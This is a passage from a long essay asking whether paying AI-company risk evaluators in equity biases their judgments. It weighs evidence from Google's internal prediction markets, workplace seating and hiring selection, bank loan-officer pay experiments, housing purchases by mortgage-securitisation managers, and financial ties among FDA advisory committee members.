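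By the end of the period the optimism had essentially disappeared. The prizes alone can't have corrected it, because Google offered them from the start, when the bias was greatest. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders learned from experience to bet against the optimists, and that traders who did badly tended to drop out. Both require regular results, which Google's markets produced every quarter but people judging the risk of rare disasters don't get. A market also lets a few sceptics correct the price, because they profit from other people's mistakes, whereas a sceptic on a team that has to agree on a report gains nothing by holding out.

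The other two companies in the study suggest that employees are not optimistic about everything. At Koch Industries, an industrial conglomerate, a small group of selected staff bet on outside matters such as commodity prices and economic statistics. They showed almost no bias, although their only reward was publicity for the best traders. At Ford, employees bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, and badly overestimated the ones that had only lukewarm support among the staff. Ford's traders could express optimism only by buying, so some of the overestimation may reflect a preference for buying over selling. Cowgill and Zitzewitz named only Google's optimism as the most notable flaw when they published the work.

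The best evidence that colleagues change each other's minds comes from comparing where Google employees sat with how they bet. An employee was 12 to 20 per cent more likely to take a given side in a trade if a colleague sitting ten feet away had already taken it. The effect weakened with distance, and people on different floors of the same building agreed no more than people in different cities.

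Google moved its American staff about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could check whether employees agreed because like-minded people had chosen to sit together. An employee's bets resembled those of her current neighbours and of the people she had sat near three months earlier, but barely resembled those of the people she would sit near three months later. So proximity seems to have caused the agreement. Neighbours could have been sharing useful information as easily as bias, though, and most of the bets concerned matters outside people's main jobs, on which they may have been easy to persuade.

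### Shares or surroundings?

Google's records also provide some of the best evidence from a real workplace that shares influence employees. A third study, Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, found that on days when the share price rose, employees reported being more satisfied with the company and were more over-optimistic about its performance. The effects on mood and many kinds of behaviour were larger among people who had received more shares and options.

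Employees with large grants might simply have been more excitable. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had no experiment to rule that out, but they found that these employees were more sensitive than others to Google's share price but no more sensitive to the stock market as a whole. Scores on a personality test of emotional ups and downs also had no meaningful link with grant size. Both results make it more likely that owning the shares was the cause.

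This is harder to apply to risk judges, because the effects lasted a day or two and a serious risk assessment takes longer. Employees also became stricter on days when the price rose, giving lower marks to colleagues' ideas and being tougher on the job applicants they interviewed. An evaluator who feels good about her company's prospects might still be strict about the model she is assessing.

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who has pledged half of his equity, doubts that shares are the main problem. He thinks a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco has easily ten times as much effect on how a person approaches these questions as owning shares does. He readily admits that other things bias him, including his social circle, a secure job with high status, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the attraction of being in the know. But he doesn't notice himself thinking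 about his shares when he argues inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money.

Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. Thomas accepted that outsiders had good reason to worry about this, but he remained confident. The experiment with hired agents supports the reply, since the agents greatly underestimated the effect of their role.

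The objection also applies to what Thomas says about his friends. If he can't observe how his shares affect his judgment, he can't observe how his friends affect it either, so he could be overestimating or underestimating how much his friends influence him compared with his shares. The seating plans give him some support, because they show that surroundings can change opinions on small matters within a few months, but they don't show whether friends or shares have the larger influence.

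If he is right about the factor of ten, paying judges in cash instead of shares would reduce their bias very little. Take the judge whose biases lowered her log-odds by 1.5, bringing her estimate down from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Suppose her surroundings account for ten elevenths of that drop in log-odds and her shares for the rest. Selling the shares would raise her estimate to 2.8 per cent, while neutral surroundings would raise it to 8.8 per cent.

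Another participant thought the comparison missed the point, since a person could turn down equity and also plan how to resist her friends' opinions. That seems right, because a larger bias elsewhere is a reason to ignore equity only if dealing with one interferes with dealing with the other. A person's surroundings can also bias her in either direction. Berkeley is home to several organisations concerned about AI catastrophes, so living there could make an employee more pessimistic than her colleagues.

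### Optimists who were optimists already

Hiring alone can fill a company with optimists, even if colleagues never influence one another. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical AI company that must choose between losing 20 per cent of its market share and taking a 10 per cent risk of destroying the world. People's beliefs about that risk vary. If the company hires only those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its staff will approve the dangerous option in good faith.

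A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the true risk is 10 per cent, or −2.20 in log-odds, and that people's judgments are spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody in this population is biased. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and they balance. Now suppose that only people who put the risk below 10 per cent join the company. The average of the lower half of a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations below the middle, so

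average log-odds of those who join = −2.20 − 0.80 = −3.00

which corresponds to a risk of about 4.8 per cent. Nobody has changed her mind or been influenced by money. Paying these people in cash would leave the figure at 4.8 per cent, because their beliefs never depended on their pay.

The shift of 0.80 is slightly larger than the 0.75 shift that a hypothetical $300,000 stake produced in the earlier example. An outsider who saw only the company's estimate of about 5 per cent couldn't tell whether shares or recruitment had caused it.

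In practice, some worried people join and some optimists don't. If people whose estimates are above 10 per cent joined half as often as those below it, the average among those who joined would be 7.8 per cent. But selection has more effect when people disagree more. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and only the lower half joining, the average falls to 2.2 per cent. Ambiguous evidence makes this problem worse too, because it gives a company a wider range of sincere opinions to recruit from.

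Asking more employees doesn't help. Averaging many estimates from people chosen at random cancels the errors and brings the result close to 10 per cent, but averaging employees' estimates brings it close to 4.8 per cent, with greater confidence as the group grows. A recruit who starts at 9 per cent will find that most of her colleagues are more optimistic than she is. She may reasonably take their agreement as evidence that she is wrong, even though selection can produce that agreement.

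A company can end up with like-minded employees without anyone planning it. Bénabou describes earlier work by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which people with different beliefs sort themselves through the labour market, and managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. A recruiter who looks for "culture fit" might have the same effect without asking what candidates think about risk. She might also prefer people who don't make trouble, and the company could then end up with judges who believe the risk is 10 per cent but keep quiet about it. That would be misreporting rather than optimism.

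Equity could attract optimists, who expect the shares to be worth more, so paying cash instead might slowly change who applies. But it can't change how existing staff were selected.

### Who joins AI companies, and who leaves

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* with the impression that selection is very real at the company. Many people who worry about human extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI, and those who do join and care a lot often become stressed and leave. OpenAI hardly ever fires anyone over these concerns, leogao says, and most of those who left over them felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go.

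Leogao guesses that the vast majority of the staff don't regard extinction as a serious prospect, and that perhaps a majority don't take human-level AI seriously either. This differs somewhat from the optimism in the worked example, where everybody has considered the danger and some have decided it is small. Most people treat their job as just a job and have no firm opinion about where the technology is going. People who write risk assessments for a living have to form an opinion, so the views of the rest of the staff may be a poor guide to theirs.

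Leogao also thinks many people at OpenAI, especially senior ones, no longer work for financial gain, because very capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or found companies. If so, those who stay may care less about their shares than the size of their holdings suggests. These are one person's guesses about a company that had roughly doubled in size every year, and they are hard to check.

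Another commenter described a belief that might attract people who do take the danger seriously. Employees often think that their own company will use its influence better than whichever company would replace it. This can be sensible, but the commenter was troubled that so many people at so many AI companies believe it. If the staff of three rival companies each think that theirs is the most responsible, at least two of the groups are wrong, and each company may have recruited the people who believed in it.

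Anthropic's hiring shows that selection can also favour people who worry. The question about the stock going to zero comes from a "culture interview" that, according to Axios, every candidate must go through. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may be why some applicants remember a question about a stock crash and others a more general one about giving up revenue for safety. Two former employees said the question was not asked in their time, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. One poster told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and got the impression that this was the wrong answer.

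If the interview works, Anthropic's staff should care less about their shares than people who took similar jobs elsewhere, and equity should bias them less. But candidates can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. Axios also reports, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which suggests he isn't sure the interview screens out people who join for the wrong ones.

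Even an honest answer shows only what a candidate would want once everyone agrees that the company has to stop. A risk judge's difficulty comes earlier, when she has to decide whether the evidence is bad enough to justify stopping. Someone who would gladly give up her shares to prevent a disaster can still talk herself into believing that no disaster is coming. A person who thinks AI is very dangerous but that Anthropic is the company to handle it would do well in the interview, yet might trust Anthropic's own models too much.

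Safety teams probably select for worry more strongly than companies as a whole, because people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to spend their careers on it. In the worked example, if only people who put the risk above 10 per cent joined the team, their average estimate, calculated in log-odds, would be 20 per cent. Paying them in cash wouldn't correct that error either. If equity made them more optimistic, it might even accidentally bring their estimates closer to the truth.

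Departures can then reverse the effect of this selection. Suppose the more worried half of that team resigns, as leogao says worried people at OpenAI often do. The average among those who remain falls to 13 per cent, although none of them has become less worried. The departures make the team more accurate here because it was too pessimistic, but if the true risk were 20 per cent, they would make the team less accurate. An outsider who sees a safety team's estimates fall over several years therefore can't conclude from that alone that shares or colleagues have biased its members.

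A survey that compared risk estimates by employer would have the same difficulty. Researchers could learn much more by asking people before they start work, two years later, and again if they leave. If recruits already averaged 4.8 per cent on their first day and stayed there, recruitment would be the likely cause. If they started at 10 per cent and drifted down, while people who had turned down similar offers did not, something about working at the company would be changing their minds. The researchers would still have to find out whether it was the shares.

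## Banking: judges paid with and without a stake

A bank's loan officer does much the same job as an AI risk judge. She reads a file, estimates how likely the borrower is to default, and approves or refuses the loan. Banks pay loan officers in different ways, so researchers can compare the judgments officers make under each kind of pay.

Pay could change a loan officer's estimate of the risk, or only how much risk she accepts. An officer who thinks a borrower has a 60 per cent chance of repaying might refuse the loan if she earns a salary but approve it if she earns commission, even though her estimate is the same. If stakes work mostly in the second way, an AI company could keep paying evaluators in equity, provided it could ensure they reported their estimates honestly and gave the decision to somebody else. That arrangement would fail if equity also changed what the evaluators believed.

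### Indian loan officers under three pay schemes

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The typical participant was 35 and had worked in banking for ten years. The officers assessed real applications for unsecured small-business loans of $3,000 to $10,000, which a large lender had already processed. They saw only the information the lender had at the time, while the researchers knew which borrowers later fell behind on their payments.

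Each session had six files: four loans that performed well, one that went bad and one application the lender had turned down. The officers didn't know these proportions. They came back for up to 15 sessions, and each time the researchers assigned them a pay scheme at random. Every scheme included 100 rupees for turning up.

In the baseline scheme, an officer also earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, 10 for declining an application and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. In the penalty scheme, she earned 50 rupees for approving a loan that performed, lost 100 for approving one that defaulted and got nothing for declining. The volume bonus paid 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the loan performed, and nothing for declining. The typical participant's regular job paid about 125 rupees an hour, so these sums were not trivial. Nobody worked for a flat fee alone,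 so the experiment compares different kinds of stake but doesn't test the effect of having none.

The schemes would lead an officer who cared only about money to different decisions even if her beliefs never changed. If p is her estimate of the chance that the borrower repays, she should approve when:

- baseline: 20p > 10, so p is above 50 per cent
- penalty: 50p − 100(1 − p) > 0, so p is above 67 per cent
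- volume bonus: always

The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The researchers paid nothing for these ratings and reminded the officers that session staff never reviewed the ratings. The officers therefore had little reason to misstate their opinions, which makes the ratings the most useful part of the experiment for judging whether pay changes belief.

| | Baseline | Penalty | Volume bonus |
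|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, all applications | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Approved, loans that performed | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Approved, loans that went bad | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Average rating (higher is safer) | 70.8 | 74.0 | 72.5 |

Cole and colleagues found that the volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between officers and files. Officers on the bonus approved more bad loans but also more good ones, so they got 65 per cent of decisions right, against 64 per cent in the other two schemes. Loans approved under the penalty scheme were the most profitable, earning the lender $801 on average, compared with $693 in the baseline scheme and $648 with the volume bonus.

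The effect on the ratings is much less clear than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, the volume bonus inflated ratings by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but no estimate in the paper's table of rating results is above 0.16. In one analysis in that table, the bonus raised the overall rating by 0.145 standard deviations, or about two points out of 100, which could fairly easily be due to chance. In another, which compares each officer's ratings under different schemes and adjusts for differences between the files, the effect is 0.006 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point.

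The second analysis deserves more weight. Some officers rate everybody generously and others rate everybody harshly, and removing those habits from the comparison halves the margin of error. What remains is enough to make an inflation of much more than one point unlikely. The same kind of comparison still finds the 8-point rise in approvals. The volume bonus therefore seems to have changed what the officers did and left what they thought almost untouched. (The raw averages are a poor guide here. The officers facing the penalty gave the highest ratings, and that difference also nearly disappears after the adjustments.)

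Even if the rise in ratings is real, the officers may not have fooled themselves. Cole and colleagues mention wishful thinking as one explanation, but they cannot separate it from two others. An officer who looks less carefully finds fewer problems, and an officer who worries about her reputation may raise the rating of a loan she is about to approve so that it matches her decision. Carelessness doesn't look like the main explanation, because officers on the volume bonus opened about as many sections of each file as they did under the baseline scheme.

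The result fits Mayraz's theory that only a stake in the facts changes belief. The volume bonus gave the officer a stake only in the verdict, since she got 20 rupees whether or not the borrower repaid. Equity is partly a stake in the facts, so the Indian ratings don't rule out that it biases beliefs.

The penalty scheme comes a little closer to equity. Once an officer had approved a loan, she was 150 rupees better off if it was good than if it was bad, so an officer prone to wishful thinking would be tempted to think well of it. The ratings hardly changed under this scheme either. But an officer could avoid the stake by declining the application, whereas an employee who owns shares keeps them whatever verdict she gives. The penalty also gave officers a strong reason to look for faults.

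### Delay, age and character

Shares often pay off years after an employee receives them, and a reward that distant might influence a judge less. Cole and colleagues tested a short delay by holding back some officers' incentive pay for three months. In these sessions the officers could pay to see more of each file. The penalty scheme made them buy more information when they were paid immediately, but the delay removed most or all of that increase.

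Delaying the volume bonus had much less effect on approvals. They were 9 to 11 points above the baseline with an immediate bonus and 8 to 9 points above it with a bonus paid three months later. A delay seems to weaken the reason for checking carefully more than it weakens the temptation to approve. Three months is short compared with a typical holding period for shares, but the result gives little reason to think that slow vesting would make equity in AI companies harmless.

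The officers responded to more than money. The volume bonus gave them a financial reason to approve every application, yet they turned down 16 per cent. Each refusal cost them 20 rupees, about ten minutes of their normal wages. They may have cared about doing the job properly, or about what other people would think of them.

The officers also differed from one another more than the pay schemes changed their behaviour. In the baseline scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort looked at 45 per cent more of each file than one at the 25th percentile, while moving an officer from the baseline to the penalty scheme increased the amount she read by 23 per cent. Officers who scored as optimists on a personality test also gave higher ratings. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing its judges well than by adjusting their pay, at least if it wants them to read the whole file.

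Concern for their careers may have made these officers more careful. Officers aged 60 looked at about a tenth less of the file than those aged 30, as one would expect if younger officers had more to gain from a good reputation. Accuracy helps a loan officer's career because the bank can soon measure it by the defaults on loans she approved. An AI evaluator may instead have a career incentive to approve.

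### An American bank moves from salary to commission

Everyone in the Indian experiment had some incentive pay. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studies a change closer to the one Scholl has in mind, but in the opposite direction. A large American bank had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary for many years. In January 2005 it moved about half of those in its New England division to 80 per cent of their old salary plus a bonus.

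Half of the bonus depended on how much money an officer lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly she made decisions. An officer lost the bonus if a later review found fault with more than 5 per cent of her approvals. A merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and only officers on one of them moved to the new scheme. Which system an officer was on had little to do with her attitude to risk, though it wasn't randomly assigned, and the two groups had looked alike in 2004. The data cover more than 130 officers and 30,000 applications over two years.

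The bank wanted its officers to find new customers. Agarwal and Ben-David detected no rise in the number or quality of applications, but officers on commission approved 59 per cent of them in 2005, against 51 per cent for those still on salary. The officers on commission made about 31 per cent more loans than they would have otherwise, and their average loan was about 15 per cent larger. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 4.3 per cent.

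As in India, officers rated the risk of each application, here on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating did not change, either for all applications or for those the officers approved. But the chance of default on an approved loan rose from 4.3 to 5.5 per cent, an increase of 0.26 in log-odds. If the ratings reflected what the officers believed, they were underestimating the risk.

That figure probably overstates any error in the ratings, because the ratings described the applicant and part of the added risk came from the size of the loans. Officers on commission lent more than the customer had asked for in 17 per cent of cases, compared with about 3.5 per cent for other officers. A customer who could repay the amount she requested may struggle to repay a larger one, even if the officer rated her fairly.

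But the quality of the ratings also seems to have declined. Among officers on salary, a worse rating made approval less likely. Under commission, this link was about two-thirds weaker and no longer statistically significant, while credit scores from an outside agency counted for more. The officers' ratings also stopped predicting which borrowers would default. If the officers had formed the same opinions as before and merely ignored them, the ratings should have kept predicting defaults.

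Agarwal and Ben-David argue that the officers were overlooking unfavourable "soft information", which an officer learns by asking a customer about her business and which nobody else at the bank can easily check. An applicant with good credit scores and a worrying story about her largest client would have had more trouble getting a loan in 2004 than in 2005. The commission changed decisions, and it probably also made the judgments behind them less informative, although not more favourable on average.

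Haste may explain part of this. The bonus rewarded speed, and officers made decisions about three days faster than the usual 40. An officer who skips a follow-up call learns less about the customer, so her rating becomes less reliable even if she has no wish to believe the loan is safe. At an AI company, equity might also give an evaluator a reason to finish quickly if a delay costs the company money, but a fixed minimum period for testing would address haste without changing pay.

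The ratings at this bank were not private either. They helped determine the loan's terms, so officers on commission had a reason to rate loans more favorably than they thought was right. The average could have stayed the same because honest pessimism offset any inflated ratings. This makes the Indian ratings better evidence about belief, though the American study is better evidence about what happens at work over a whole year.

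### A second signature

The loan officers in New England made credit decisions in a committee with their branch manager. The manager's pay and prospects depended on how well the branch's credit decisions turned out, not on the officers' bonuses. The manager therefore had a reason to stop bad loans, but the bad loans still went through.

The likely reason is that the manager had not interviewed the customer. She saw the credit scores, the accounts and the officer's rating, and depended on the officer for the rest. If that is right, a company can't protect itself by having someone without a stake sign the final document if everyone who gathers the evidence has one. For example, a chief executive with no shares would still read a risk report that shareholders had drafted.

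Bénabou's theory gives a reason to remove equity from the people at the top, but at the bank a problem passed upwards because information was missing from what those lower down reported. Both can happen, so if a company pays only one level of its risk judges in cash instead of equity, bias may still enter at the other.

The bank ended the pilot after a year. Its risk-management division, which monitored the results every month, advised at the beginning of 2006 that defaults were higher than expected, and management put every officer back on a fixed salary. The bank had taken a stake away from people who had been judging with it, but Agarwal and Ben-David had no applications from after the change. So we can't tell from their data whether the officers' ratings became useful again in 2006, or whether some officers went on approving the kind of loan they had approved on commission, as Chen and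 Gesche's advisers did with their lottery.

### Gaming a fixed rule

A bank that distrusts its loan officers' opinions can lend by formula instead. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied lending that depended entirely on recorded facts about the applicant and a cut-off score. The officers still earned more by making more loans.

The officers increasingly ran applications more than once to move them over the cut-off. The repeated attempts depended on where the cut-off was, and the pattern also appeared when the cut-off changed. Officers who were only correcting honest mistakes would have rerun applications about equally often on both sides of it. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default, so the extra attempts were making the files less accurate.

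This looks like misreporting rather than sincere belief, because an officer has to know the cut-off to aim for it. Paying officers by salary should reduce it. The evaluator in the earlier example, who reruns a safety test only when the result is alarming, behaves similarly, but she may think she is being thorough. Whether or not the behaviour is deliberate, a fixed threshold for a dangerous capability doesn't remove the problem if the person running the test can choose how many times to run it and which result to record.

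### What securitisation managers did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large numbers of mortgages, combined them into securities and sold those to investors, a practice called securitisation. A popular explanation of the crisis is that the people running this business knew house prices couldn't stay so high but misreported their views because they were earning so much.

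Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether mid-level securitisation managers expected a crash by looking at the homes they bought and sold for themselves between 2004 and 2006. We can't tell from a manager's statements at work whether she is sincere, because her bonus depends on them. But she buys her home with her own money, no client or employer rewards her for buying it, and she bears the loss if the price falls. If she privately expected a crash, she had good reason to sell, or at least to put off buying a bigger place.

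On average, the managers neither timed the market nor acted cautiously, and their transactions gave no sign that they were aware of trouble in the housing market as a whole. Some groups increased their housing investments particularly aggressively. A manager whose income already depended on mortgages had a good reason to keep her savings out of property, so buying more suggests she really was confident in housing.

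In an earlier draft (2012), Cheng and colleagues also compared the managers with real estate lawyers, who did better with their own homes. The lawyers presumably knew a lot about property too, and many of them would have earned more while the market was busy. So knowing about property and benefiting from a healthy housing market don't seem to be enough to cause the managers' mistake. Something more specific to securitisation may have caused it, such as the managers' bonuses, their colleagues or the models they used to price mortgages.

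However, people's decisions about their own homes are an imprecise guide to what they think prices will do. Suppose a manager owned a $1 million home and expected its price to fall by 10 per cent. Selling would have saved her $100,000, but fees, taxes and the move might have cost $70,000, and she would then have had to pay rent and perhaps find her children a new school. She could sensibly have stayed even though she expected the fall. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the managers having foreseen a crash, but less strongly against their having had doubts.

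The result also doesn't show that money was irrelevant. A person can come to believe something sincerely because she is paid to, and years of bonuses from mortgage securities might have had that effect. Cheng and colleagues ask for an account of the crisis that includes beliefs as well as incentives. Their evidence makes it less plausible that a manager with a fixed salary would have revealed a truth she already knew. If she believed in the market, changing her pay in 2006 would not have changed what she had to report.

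It would be hard to repeat this test on people who judge AI risk. An evaluator who keeps her shares after she is free to sell them probably expects the company to do well, but we can infer little from this about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. She might see a 3 per cent chance of disaster and a 97 per cent chance of great profits, and keep the shares for the profits. Selling them would not help her if the disaster were bad enough. The managers' homes were informative because a person who foresaw a housing crash could protect himself from it.

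### Pay for the people who watch the business

In 2009, in response to the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, set out the principle that banks should pay their control staff independently of the business they oversee. For example, someone who oversees the mortgage department should not get a bonus that rises with the department's profits.

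This is the closest banking comes to Scholl's proposal, but it is narrower. It removes a risk manager's stake in one department, and she may still want the bank as a whole to prosper. Suppose she owns $200,000 of the bank's shares and the mortgage department earns 5 per cent of its profits. If she had the department closed, her shares might lose about $10,000 in value. An evaluator with $200,000 of shares in a company that sells only AI models could lose nearly all of that by giving a similar verdict.

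For that reason, an AI company with a single business can't simply copy the rule. To pay its risk judges independently of the business they review, it would have to pay them without equity.

American regulators had applied similar reasoning to stock analysts in a 2003 settlement that separated research from investment banking. An analyst who praises a company can help her bank win that company's business, and the separation was meant to stop this from influencing her. But it did not make her disinterested, since her employer may still earn commission when investors trade on her advice, and she may hope for promotion.

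The New England pilot provides a little evidence about control staff. The risk-management division noticed the rising defaults and had the scheme stopped. But Agarwal and Ben-David don't report how the bank paid the people in that division, so its success can't be credited to their pay. The division also had the advantage of receiving results every month and having management take its advice.

A bank that reforms its risk department may change both the independence and the authority of its risk managers. If its losses then fall, the cause could be that risk managers no longer gain from the business they oversee, or that traders now have to listen to them. To find out whether pay matters, one would have to compare banks that changed how they paid their risk managers without changing those managers' powers. Comparing strong and weak risk departments would answer a different question, because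 risk managers can have a veto and still own plenty of shares, or have a flat salary and no influence.

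## Medicine: judges with and without financial ties

Few comparisons in medicine are as direct as a bank moving its loan officers from salary to commission. But on American drug committees, experts with financial ties to a company and experts without them hear the same evidence and vote on the same drug. Medical researchers have also studied how attachment to a treatment affects trial results, and what changes when the people judging the results don't know which patients received the treatment.

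### Votes on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. For many of these decisions, it asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The experts study the trial results, hear from the manufacturer (the "sponsor") and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many also earn money from drug companies by consulting or giving talks, and some own shares in them.

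Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor as for members without ties (p = 0.03). For members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). These p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.04 to 2.14 for the first ratio and 0.77 to 1.75 for the second.

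An odds ratio of 1.49 is an increase of 0.40 in log-odds. If 70 per cent of members without ties voted for a drug, about 78 per cent of those with a tie only to its sponsor would vote for it.

These results don't establish that ties to several companies cancel out, so they don't support treating an evaluator with shares in three rival AI developers as effectively neutral. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance, and members with several ties may differ from the others in ways unrelated to money.

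The kind of tie seems to matter. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Pham-Kanter, *The Milbank Quarterly*, 2014) found that committee members who owned part of the sponsor but not its competitors were more likely to vote for it, as were its paid speakers. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds ratio for a favorable vote was 4.97 (p = 0.005), although the implied 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 15. Advisory boards normally pay a fee that doesn't rise with the company's share price, so a tie can be strongly associated with favorable votes without involving equity.

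The shareholdings in these studies were small by the standards of AI companies. In the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their wealth, invested in an affected company. The evaluator with $2 million in vested shares from the earlier examples could not have voted, so FDA committees provide little evidence about how a stake of that size affects a judge's decisions.

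GAO (2026), the American government's audit office, explains that FDA committee members still may not take part in meetings that could affect their own financial interests. The FDA can make an exception, for instance if it badly needs a member's expertise. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has concentrated on scientific members and paid less attention to the indirect ties of patient and consumer representatives whose organisations receive drug-company money.

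### Whether the tied votes changed the outcome

A financial tie can influence a member's vote without changing the committee's advice. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting expert declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of them. The study also recounted one vote from each of 76 meetings about specific drugs, leaving out the experts who had ties.

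The recount didn't change any result from favourable to unfavourable, or the reverse. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. Most of the 31 declines could have come from counting fewer votes rather than from bias. Many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing any three members from a 12–0 vote reduces the margin from 12 to 9.

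Comparing members within the same meeting is more informative. Lurie and colleagues found that members with any relevant tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). For a tie to the sponsor, the ratio was 0.74, but this estimate came from only 11 meetings and its interval was 0.39 to 1.39. That interval overlaps with the one for Pham-Kanter's result, so the two studies don't clearly conflict.

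Experts with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the new drug (1.12 to 1.28), even though a person with money in a rival company should, if anything, hope that it fails. Lurie and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that having any tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If so, the experts' votes reflected their outlook more than their financial interests. But Pham-Kanter's much larger study found no detectable bias among members with ties to competitors, so the result may not be reliable.

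Members with financial ties did change the outcome of one well-known meeting. In 2005, a committee voted on the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Experts who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, and experts without conflicts cast 56 per cent. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied. It is a poor guide to the usual effect because it attracted attention for its striking split.

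A calculation shows why modest bias seldom changes a committee's advice. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled three studies containing 17,816 individual votes. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote in favour (1.07 to 1.21). Take a committee of 12 that needs seven votes, and suppose that each member without a tie has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. The ratio of 1.14 would raise that chance to about 68 per cent for a member with a tie. If everyone votes independently, the drug wins a majority:

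- 67 per cent of the time if nobody has a tie
- 72 per cent of the time if three members have one
- 86 per cent of the time if all 12 have one

The drug committees are mostly in the middle position, because experts without ties usually outnumber the rest. An AI company whose risk judges all own shares is in the last position, so the same small bias in each person matters more at the company, even before considering the size of the stakes.

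### Companies choose whom to pay

None of these ratios measures what would happen if a member gave up her financial tie, because drug companies offer consulting contracts to doctors who know the field, and probably to those who already like the product.

Suppose that half of all specialists are enthusiastic about a new drug and would vote for it 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are doubtful and would vote for it 50 per cent of the time. Specialists as a whole would then vote yes 70 per cent of the time. If the company picks enthusiasts for four in five places on its paid advisory board, the board members will vote yes 82 per cent of the time. Their odds of voting yes are 1.95 times those of specialists as a whole, a larger ratio than the 1.49 in Pham-Kanter's study, even though the fees haven't changed anybody's mind. Cancelling the fees would not change how the board members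 vote.

This is prior selection again, and it can also hide a real effect. If companies mostly hire accomplished researchers, and accomplished researchers are harder to impress, the fee could make their votes more favorable while their expertise makes them less so. A simple comparison of judges with and without ties would then show no difference.

In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate FDA advisers' skill from their bias. They collected data on each adviser's degrees, publications and grants, and estimated a model of voting in which every member has a level of skill and a bias connected with financial ties. Advisers with ties had generally published more and won more government grants. Ties were associated with both more favourable votes and greater skill. But when the researchers used the model to simulate votes without the ties, the probability of voting for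 a drug changed only slightly.

This is about as close as the medical evidence comes to the question of paying judges in cash, and it suggests a small effect. But that result depends on the model, because nobody observed the same advisers with and without their ties. An adviser who gives up a consulting contract still has her past opinions and her friends at the company. In the experiment with financial advisers, people kept recommending the lottery after their bonus ended.

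A stronger claim is that advisers with ties are better judges. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions, reasoning that the agency's own scientists are expert and take no money from drug companies. Members with conflicts were around 40 per cent less likely to disagree with a decision to approve. If the agency's decisions were right, excluding these members would make the advice worse.

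The FDA's decision is a doubtful yardstick, however. The agency hears the committee's vote before it decides, so the votes may influence the standard that is supposed to test them. A member who simply votes yes more often will also disagree with fewer approvals, whether or not she understands the drug better. Golec and Cooper's second yardstick was the sponsor's share price, which should barely move if investors expected the vote. On that measure, members with and without conflicts did equally well. (A lawyer from the drug company Pfizer sat on the board overseeing the institute that published the report. That doesn't make the report wrong, but readers of a study about conflicts of interest would want to know it.)

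*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies published up to 2022 and found mixed evidence linking committee members' financial ties to their votes. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for those without.

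The speakers are probably the clearest case of selection. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 times a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. A company will fly in a patient whom the drug has helped. She may be sincere, and would have said the same thing if she had paid for her own ticket.

### Guidelines, reviews and editorials

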